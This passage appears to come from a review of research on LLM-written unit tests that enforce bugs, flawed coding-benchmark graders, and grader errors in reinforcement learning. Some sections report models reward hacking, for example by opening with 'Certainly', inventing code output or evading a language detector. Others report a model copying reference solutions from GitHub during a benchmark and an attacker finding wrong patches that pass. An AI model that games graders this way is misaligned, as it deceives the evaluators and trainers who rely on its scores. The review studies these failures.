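| An order of 49 pays 5 | passes | passes | weak | yes |
| An order of 49 pays 0 | fails | fails | invalid | no |

The last column shows the "Regression Only Trap" that Harman and colleagues described. The tool discards every fault-revealing test and keeps only weak or fault-enforcing ones, however good the model is.

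Repairing a failed test can be worse than discarding it. Suppose the model correctly asserts that an order of 50 pays 0. The tool runs the test and returns "expected 0, got 5". The model can most easily make the test pass by changing the 0 to a 5, but the test would then enforce the bug it had revealed.

Developers have a good reason for the rule, because most failures come from bad tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that, on average, about half of the generated tests failed. Among tests that compiled, wrong expected values were probably the main cause of failure. A programmer who investigated every failure would spend most of that time correcting tests.

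An early example of the rule is TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta that adds tests to those engineers have already written. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe its three filters in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*. A new test must build, pass five times in a row, and run at least one line that the existing tests miss. They acknowledge that a failing test "may reveal a fault", but consider a wrong assertion more likely. The tool cannot tell the two apart automatically, and they wanted the whole process to be automatic, so it discards every test that fails.

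In a trial on 86 existing test classes (groups of related tests), the tool wrote at least one new test that built for 75% of the classes. For 57%, it wrote at least one that passed reliably, and for 25%, at least one that also ran lines of code that the existing tests didn't. When Meta used the tool at three events in late 2023, engineers accepted 73% of its suggestions.

That review gives engineers a chance to notice a wrong expected value. At the two Instagram events, they rejected five suggestions, two because they had no assertion, two because they tested more than one thing, and one because it tested trivial code. They rejected none for a wrong expected value. The values may all have been right, or nobody may have checked them against a requirement.

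The third filter can also remove the most useful inputs. Tests for orders of 49 and 51 already run every line of the shop's function, so a test for an order of 50 adds no coverage, and TestGen-LLM would drop it whatever it asserted. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a good guide to how effective generated tests were when the model had worked from correct code, but not when it had worked from buggy code.

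### Which side does a model take?

The pass-only rule explains why finished test suites lack fault-revealing tests, but not whether models would write them if tools kept tests that fail. The study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis is a useful start because it involved no such rule. They showed a model some Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. The code and the assertion could each be correct or faulty, which gave four conditions. A model that judged an assertion by the intended behaviour would give the same answer whether the code was correct or faulty.

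The tests came from 24 open-source projects. The researchers made the faulty code with a tool that replaces small parts of a program with plausible alternatives. The wrong assertions were written by language models and failed on the correct code. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer when given the whole class and its documentation.

| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
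| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | not reported | not reported |

The first two columns both concern correct assertions, but the four older models were 7 to 16 percentage points less likely to accept them when the code was faulty. In one case, a model rejected the correct value because the method "is expected to return -2", an expectation it had derived from the code.

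The individual percentages are harder to interpret because most of the older models tended to reject assertions. A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 0% in the first two columns and 100% in the last two. Models also rejected some correct assertions for being too vague, although they were asked only whether the assertions were correct. These tendencies affect both of the first two columns, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure.

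In the last two columns, models rejected wrong assertions more often when the code was faulty. However, the researchers did not choose the wrong assertions to match the faulty code, so many of these assertions probably disagreed with both versions, and a model could reject those without knowing what the code was for. None of the four conditions isolates the harder case of an assertion that agrees with the bug, such as "an order of 50 pays 5".

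A later version of the paper added GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. It was much more accurate than the older models when the code was correct, but its accuracy fell by 27 points when the code was faulty. A likely explanation is that a model that reads code well is better at detecting when an assertion disagrees with the code, and then treats the code as correct. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy or asking it to summarise the code first made little difference.

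Names made more difference. In another experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the informative names in developer-written tests with the kind EvoSuite produces, so that `shouldThrowForExistingPath` became `test0` and `path` became `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the whole class as context fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, and the other models also did worse. The original names describe some of the intended behaviour, much as `FREE_FROM` would in the shop's code. Some tools use EvoSuite to write the prefix and a language model to write the assertion, so the model has to work without such names.

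When the code was correct, the models' assertions were good enough for regression testing. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they caught slightly more mutants than EvoSuite's assertions did in the same tests.

### Tests written before and after the code

Programmers rarely ask a model to judge someone else's assertion. More often, they ask a model for some code and then ask the same model to test it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures what happens when that code is wrong.

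The researchers used short Python tasks from three public collections, each with a written description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. If any solutions to a task failed at least one test but no more than half, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest. These faults were therefore fairly hard to find, and they came from models, unlike the artificial faults in the 2024 study.

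The models then wrote tests from the description alone, from the code alone, or from both. They could repair tests that did not compile but not tests that failed, so the pass-only rule could not affect the results. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the reference.

Every model detected the most faults when given only the description. Adding the faulty code lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Detection was only about 2 points higher with both than with the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

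The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session, where the faulty solution appeared as the model's earlier answer and the user then asked for tests. Overall, tests written after faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of that code detected 25%.

Asking the models to reason more carefully did not close the gap. The researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason through the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. They also tried having the model summarise the code first, or check its finished tests against a series of questions. With each method, the average fault detection rate was still 13 to 16 points lower than for tests written from the description alone, compared with 13 points lower without any of these methods.

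The number of tests doesn't explain the difference either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because the tests ran more than 90% of the lines in almost every arrangement.

How often the tests *triggered* a fault is a better clue. A test triggers a fault when the faulty and reference solutions give different results for something it checks. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. Seeing the code may therefore help a model choose an input that exposes the fault, but also lead it to expect the wrong value. For example, reading `total > 50` in the shop's function gives a model an obvious reason to try an order of 50 and to expect the incorrect charge of 5.

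The descriptions in these collections are clearer than many real requirements. To see whether that mattered, Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three weakened versions of the descriptions. Tests written from the weakened versions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code.

But even with a good description and no faulty code in view, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that deriving expected values from written specifications helped, but not enough to make the tests reliable. Larger systems with changing requirements could also give different results from these short exercises.

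*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted both kinds of test directly. When models worked from buggy code, on average 3.84% of their tests were fault-enforcing and 2.98% were fault-revealing. Reasoning models tended to write more fault-enforcing tests from buggy code and more fault-revealing tests from fixed code. This fits GPT-5-mini's large drop in the earlier experiment, since in both cases the models that read code better followed it more closely, whether it was right or wrong.

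### Testing 145 changes to real projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis moved from short exercises to three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They worked with *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project. They wanted to know what would happen if a pull request contained a fault and its author accepted generated tests without checking them. The experiment had five steps:

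1. They took 145 pull requests that the projects had accepted and made 60,780 mutants, mostly by changing an operator, a constant or a returned value in the functions that each pull request had modified.
2. They ran the project's own tests and dropped every mutant that those tests caught. About 31,500 survived.
3. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 both the correct and the faulty function and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished them. It succeeded for about 17,500 mutants, and they dropped the rest.
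4. They gave the same model the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between the two. They asked for a test that covered the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass, and it never saw the correct version.
5. They ran each finished test on the faulty and the correct code.

A normal tool would have discarded any test that still failed after six turns. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the ones that covered the changed lines, because otherwise they could not have found any fault-revealing tests.

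| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Tests classified | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. Lack of skill at writing tests does not explain this, because the third step had kept only faults that Claude Haiku 4.5 could expose when it saw both versions and was asked to tell them apart. When it saw only the faulty version and had to write a passing test, it exposed fewer than one in twenty of them.

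The results varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one fault led to a fault-enforcing test. In one small SciPy pull request, seven of the nine tests were fault-enforcing, while other pull requests had none.

The model had also seen the code from before the pull request, so its tests might have been checking for the old behaviour, which a mutation could restore by accident. The researchers therefore ran the fault-enforcing tests on the old code. Only 0.2% of those they could compare matched what the old code did. Nearly all the others required behaviour that had not existed before the faulty change.

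### A SciPy test that requires a crash

One SciPy pull request, number 20284, involves a function that takes an optional *optimizer*, a routine that searches for the best value of something. The function has to check whether the caller has supplied one. Checks of this kind often look like this:

```
if optimizer is None:
    optimizer = default_optimizer
```

The mutation inverted the check. In the sketch above, `is None` would become `is not None`, so a caller who supplied no optimizer would not get the default, and the function would fail when it tried to use the missing optimizer.

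The generated test calls the SciPy function in the default way and asserts that it raises an error. The test passes on the faulty code, which does raise one. Once a programmer corrects the check in the code, the call works and the test fails. A programmer who trusted the test would conclude that the default call is supposed to raise an error.

A crash caused by a bug can be hard to recognise as a fault, because programs also raise errors deliberately, for example when a caller leaves out a required input, and the faulty code gives no clear sign that the crash is an accident. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. Even without the tests that expected an error, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing tests.

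### What happens to these tests later

Programmers keep changing a project after they merge a pull request, so a bad test might soon start to fail or be removed. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and the test that enforced it through up to 49 later pull requests. At each one, they ran the test on the updated code with and without the fault inserted.

At the end of the period, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their faults. Most of the others left the study because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their faults, because later changes had made those faults cause crashes.

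The projects' own developer-written tests later caught the fault in 36.3% of the SciPy pairs, but in only 6.1% of the Qiskit pairs and 7.6% of the pandas pairs.

These survival rates show that ordinary changes to a project rarely correct a fault-enforcing test. They don't measure how long such a test would last in practice, because the researchers put the fault back at every step and the simulation didn't include complaints, test reviews or fixes to the code.

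The researchers also let faults build up. Starting from one faulty pull request, they moved through the later ones and, where possible, added another fault and the test that enforced it. They added an average of about one fault for every two pull requests, and the longest simulations ended with 21 to 24 faults in the code.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average faults at the end | 13.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
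| Faults that a generated test still enforced | 12.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Share that the project's own tests caught | 30.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% |

The last row counts only faults that the project's tests could catch individually. Some other tests failed only when all the faults were present, so the true shares could be as high as 57%, 34% and 41%.

The faults rarely interfered with one another's tests. In 44,974 runs, other faults stopped a test from accepting its own fault only 55 times. This is partly because the design allowed only one fault per file. Charoosaei and colleagues describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, and few projects would merge a fault with every second change. It shows that fault-enforcing tests can accumulate without exposing one another, but not how fast this happens in real projects.

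### How much of the gap comes from the method?

The faults in this study were artificial. Programmers do type `>` for `>=`, but they also misunderstand requirements and choose the wrong algorithm, and simple mutations don't reproduce those mistakes. Charoosaei and colleagues read the fault-revealing tests and found that many had caught obvious, unrealistic faults. The share of fault-revealing tests could therefore be even lower for real bugs.

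The procedure also widened the gap. If the model's first attempt revealed a fault, the test failed and the model had to revise it up to five times to make it pass. The table includes only the fault-revealing tests that still failed after those revisions. Some of the fault-enforcing tests may have started as fault-revealing, but the final results do not show how many. Charoosaei and colleagues agree that the acceptance rule accounts for part of the gap and propose testing generators without it.

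The experiments with description and code suggest that the rule is not the whole cause, because showing the model faulty code reduced fault detection even when failing tests were kept. But the two studies used different kinds of faults and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from the rule and how much from the model's reading of the code.

The study also tested only one model, which was small. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that larger models could make the problem worse because they follow instructions better. That seems plausible if the instruction is to write a test that passes. A stronger model might also detect more faults, but this wouldn't help if the tool discarded the tests that revealed them.

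### When models do expose the fault

Some studies have found much better results. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real bugs from Java projects, each with a test that exposed it. They removed the assertions from the tests and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder to write new ones, without telling the models about the bug. When GPT-4o-mini saw the whole buggy class and a few example tests, it wrote assertions that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code in 74% of runs.

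The faulty code in the prompt rarely seems to have led the model to write assertions that accepted the bug here. When the prompt included the class but no examples, GPT-4o-mini's assertions compiled in about 76% of runs and distinguished the two versions in about 73%, so nearly every assertion that compiled exposed the bug. The extra code mainly helped the model write Java that compiled.

The setup made the task easier because the prefix already contained an input that triggered the bug, and models would normally have to find such an input themselves. The code and tests also helped by giving clues about the intended behaviour. In one buggy routine, which copied a list of permitted web-page elements, changes to the original list could also affect the copy. A comment described the routine as a "deep copy", meaning a fully independent one, and the test made a copy and then changed the original.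 A model could infer from this that the copy should stay the same. Bodicoat and colleagues note that they did not examine how often models would raise false alarms about code with no bug.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) also reports a large advantage for generated tests, which detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for existing human-written tests. But the model had extra retrieved context and the human-written tests were general-purpose, so the comparison does not show how the model would do against people looking for the same bugs.

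The best evidence on stronger models comes from *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 models the full statement of a programming problem and a faulty solution written by another model. In one setting, they told each model that the solution had a bug and asked for a test that exposed it. In the other, the model first had to decide whether there was a bug.

| Model | Exposed the fault when told of a bug | Exposed the fault when not told |
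| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.7% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 61.3% | 49.9% |

These models had more trouble finding an input that exposed a bug than working out the correct output for it. When they knew there was a bug and found such an input, they also gave the correct expected value about 96% of the time. This is almost the reverse of the Luxembourg result, in which seeing the code seemed to lead models to wrong expected values.

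Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, so the difference in results cannot be due only to the choice of models. Bansal and colleagues asked the models to look for a fault and gave them exact problem statements. The faults in their study may also have been easier to detect, since their solutions failed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, while Konstantinou and colleagues kept the solution to each task that failed the fewest tests. It seems that a capable model can write tests that contradict the code it is given if it also has a precise statement of the intended behaviour and some indication that the code may be wrong.

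Exact problem statements are rare in ordinary software. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to search 20 real projects for bugs rather than write tests. They compared the reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs. Of the checked reports that matched none of the maintainers' fixes, a panel of models confirmed 84% as valid. The panel's verdicts largely agreed with a human reviewer's.

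The models therefore had no general tendency to accept whatever the code did, but they tended to find different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a supported kind of input, made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. A wrong comparison can look out of place next to the surrounding code, but a model can notice a missing case only if it knows that the program should handle it, and the code may not show that.

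## What happens when the grader carries the defect?

A fault-enforcing test misleads the programmers of one project, but a faulty test in a coding benchmark distorts the score of every model evaluated on it. If developers also use such tests to train a model, the fault affects what the model learns. In both evaluation and training, the test is a *grader*, the program or model that scores answers.

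SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer solved with a pull request containing a fix and tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes that solves the problem, without seeing the tests. A patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, as well as regression tests that passed both before and after.

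The tests in the first group are fault-revealing, but their author wrote them to check one fix. Suppose the shop's programmer had moved the comparison into a new function, `ships_free`, and written a test that calls it by name. A model that only changed `>` to `>=` would stop the overcharging but fail the test, because its code has no `ships_free` function. Any detail of the programmer's fix that a test happens to depend on becomes a requirement. A regression test that records buggy behaviour as correct will also reject any patch that fixes the bug.

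In one real task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The project's programmers decided to retire the option, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose while discussing the pull request. The user hadn't mentioned a warning, so a model that only made the option work would fail the test.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By that strict standard, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions. The company dropped 68.3% of the tasks for various reasons and chose 500 of the rest for a cleaner benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

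### The hard problems in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 reasoning model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw the engineers found.

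The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many valid solutions fail before any test has run.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for work that the description doesn't request. In one case, the original pull request solved three problems in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
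- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fit neither description.

These rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 problems audited, or 16.4% of all 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct answers make a problem hard to solve, so a sample of problems that a model often failed will contain unusually many of them. It will also contain few tests that are too easy to pass, because the model would usually have passed them.

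Flawed tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework, Django, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. A model that remembers the reference solution can therefore outscore an equally capable one that has only the description.

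### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and examined failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

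Unlike the earlier figure, these percentages are shares of the whole benchmark. They could still be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the closer review. Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' pipeline put only 4.1% in this category. An independent audit, which used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, also found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task should let users register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address. A random sample can reveal such tests more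 easily than a sample of tasks that models fail.

The same audit found a task whose test requires a bug. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of". The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. Flipt's programmers later fixed the operator, but the benchmark kept the tests from before the fix. A model that follows the instructions fails this task for the same reason that the shop's corrected checkout failed its recorded test.

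*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired version of the benchmark. It counts a task as valid only if the tests pass all solutions that follow the instructions and fail all others. One automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for revision, and a later round flagged 200. The first audit also looked at difficulty and reward hacking, so some of the 387 tasks may not have had broken tests. The repaired version also blocks network access, because a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

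In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without the labels for each task, so outsiders can't check those conclusions or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

Another approach is to make matching the reference's behaviour the stated goal. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a model has to rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original any number of times. The tests check only the original's visible behaviour, and *ProgramBench* discards any test that the original fails. A bug in the original can still become part of the right answer, but the model has a fair chance of discovering it by running the original.

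### Wrong patches that pass

Passing the tests doesn't prove a patch correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches among those that passed every test the projects' developers had written. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because of faulty extra changes.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked systems and had language models write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests missed. They then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed, and wrote more tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches, about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

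Yu and colleagues' main example shows how hard it is to strengthen a test without adding a new hidden requirement. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches didn't, but they passed because the original test used only a text password. They fail the stronger test, which also includes passwords such as whole numbers. Yu and colleagues treat the conversion as a real requirement, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it's debatable whether the benchmark should require it.

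*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests, but its count of 2,184 wrong patches still depends on the remaining tests being right.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, cites a more direct attack. On 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed.

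False rejections and false acceptances can cancel out in a model's score. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks correctly, and the tests reject 60 of its correct patches but accept 60 of its 100 wrong ones. Its score is 80%, which matches its true success rate even though the tests misgraded 120 patches. The errors cancel less completely in training, because the model learns from each test result separately.

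### From score to reward

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each as 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, an answer key or a vote among the model's own answers.

Coding tasks for training, like benchmark tasks, often come from pull requests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from one such collection, SWE-Gym. Two AI models looked for assertions that might reject a correct patch. To confirm a suspected problem, one of them had to write a reasonable alternative fix and run the tests to show that they rejected it. The researchers tried to repair such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. This worked in only 184 of 588 attempts, and they removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

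To see how grader errors affect the reward, let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right. Let α be the probability that the grader rejects a right answer, and β the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Right answers then contribute *a*(1 − α) to the average reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − *a*)β, so the average is

*a*(1 − α) + (1 − *a*)β = β + (1 − α − β)*a*

If the grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time has an average reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45.

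The factor 1 − α − β, known as *J*, is also the difference between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one. The usual training methods compare each answer with others to the same question, so a bonus of β that every answer receives has no effect. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that, in a simplified model of training, right answers become more common when *J* is positive, wrong answers become more common when it is negative, and the grades favour neither when it is zero. They also trained a small language model to write Python using deliberately corrupted grades. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

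In their theory, as long as *J* is positive, errors only slow learning. Real training stops at some point, so slower learning can also produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments a model trained with correct grades scored 20.8. With *J* at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The theory assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is right. A fault-enforcing test breaks this assumption. Suppose a model writes many versions of the shop's checkout, graded by the recorded tests for orders of 49, 50 and 51. Every right version fails the test for 50, so α is 1 and *J* equals −β. Every version that passes charges 5 on an order of 50, so training can only make the bug more common. Now add 19 other tasks with perfect tests. If right and wrong answers are equally common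 on every task, the overall rates of false rejection and false acceptance are at most 5% each. The overall *J* is then at least 0.9, but training with this grader still teaches the model to overcharge on orders of 50.

### Random errors and persistent ones

Experiments with random grading errors have given reassuring results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. They randomly selected groups of answers to the same problem and inverted every grade in those groups. With correct grades, the model's average score on other problems was 0.890. Inverting 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, though the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially.

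The model could tolerate this because the errors did not persist. Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time a problem came up. Inverting a group's grades exactly reverses its effect on training, so when 20% of groups are inverted, they cancel the effect of another 20% and leave 60% of the original signal. They point out that their artificial errors do not represent a grader with lasting blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was only 0.704, in a single run.

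Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys with errors that stay the same throughout training. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and excluded 16.4% of them, mostly because they were right. A model trained on the remaining answers scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on right answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

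They also tested the effect of real human mistakes by correcting the queries for 372 of 600 sampled questions in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Unlike a model trained on the shop's logs, a learner of this kind never sees the faulty answer, so it has to produce that answer itself before the grader can reward it. A bizarre error in the answer key may therefore do little more than waste the question. An error the learner is likely to make itself is more dangerous. The wrong mathematics answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang later trained, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. Code models also readily write the same bugs as programmers, which suggests that they would often produce the faulty answer that a fault-enforcing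 test rewards.

Other persistent errors come from loopholes in how answers are checked. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect grader for arithmetic problems and used it to train two models.

| Grader's error | What the models learned | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
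| Rejects right answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Slower improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" and mostly reason correctly | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapses |

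The false rejections did less damage because the models could find another way to give a right answer. They couldn't do this if the grader rejected every right answer, as the shop's tests do. The false acceptances led to reward hacking. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the grades no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones, and the models stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Accuracy was lower with "python" because the habit that came with the word produced wrong answers.

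The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues restricted the near misses the grader accepted to one side of the right answer. The grader made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because all the errors now pushed the models in the same direction. Using a perfect grader on every tenth training step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the error.

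After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate, which reconciles most of the conflicting results. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Their search, which ran to September 2026, found audits of the graders for coding agents but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro show that such flaws are common, but they don't measure how much harm the flaws would do to a model trained on similar tasks.

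### A faulty corpus for testing AI judges

Some graders are language models, called *judges*. Researchers need test material to measure how reliable judges are, and that material can have defects too. Ballı (2026) reports one such case in unusual detail in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*.

Ballı wanted to know how well three judges could tell a factual answer from a false one in Turkish and English. A language model from DeepSeek wrote the Turkish answers. One of the judges, GLM, picked the factual answer about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. This looked like a serious weakness in Turkish, and further work seemed to confirm it:

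- The gap had first appeared with 50 items, and it persisted with 500.
- Published reports on GLM's training suggested that it had seen little Turkish.
- When a Gemini model wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, so the effect seemed to depend on which model had written the text.

The real cause was that the program applied the same five-token limit to the judges' verdicts and to DeepSeek's answers. That is enough for "A" or "B", but it cut the false answers off after about two words. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the factual answer, and the rest were other fragments. None was usable as a false answer, and where the two answers were identical, the judge had no correct choice. After Ballı raised the limit, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's items was 100%.

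Repeating the experiment did not help, because the defect was systematic. Switching the writer from DeepSeek to Gemini removed it, because Gemini's answers came through a different part of the program with no such limit, but Ballı attributed the improvement to a difference between the models. Ballı argues that statistics on the judges' behaviour could not have exposed the fault and that only reading the items did. This slightly overstates the case, since Ballı had already noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, but had explained the difference away with a theory that short texts are harder for weaker judges.

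The fault also made DeepSeek's preference for bullet points in longer answers look like a preference for plain text, because nearly all the faulty items were very short. As a judge, DeepSeek chose an answer with a bullet point over the same answer in plain text 43% of the time when the answer was one or two words long, but 81% of the time when it was 16 words or more.

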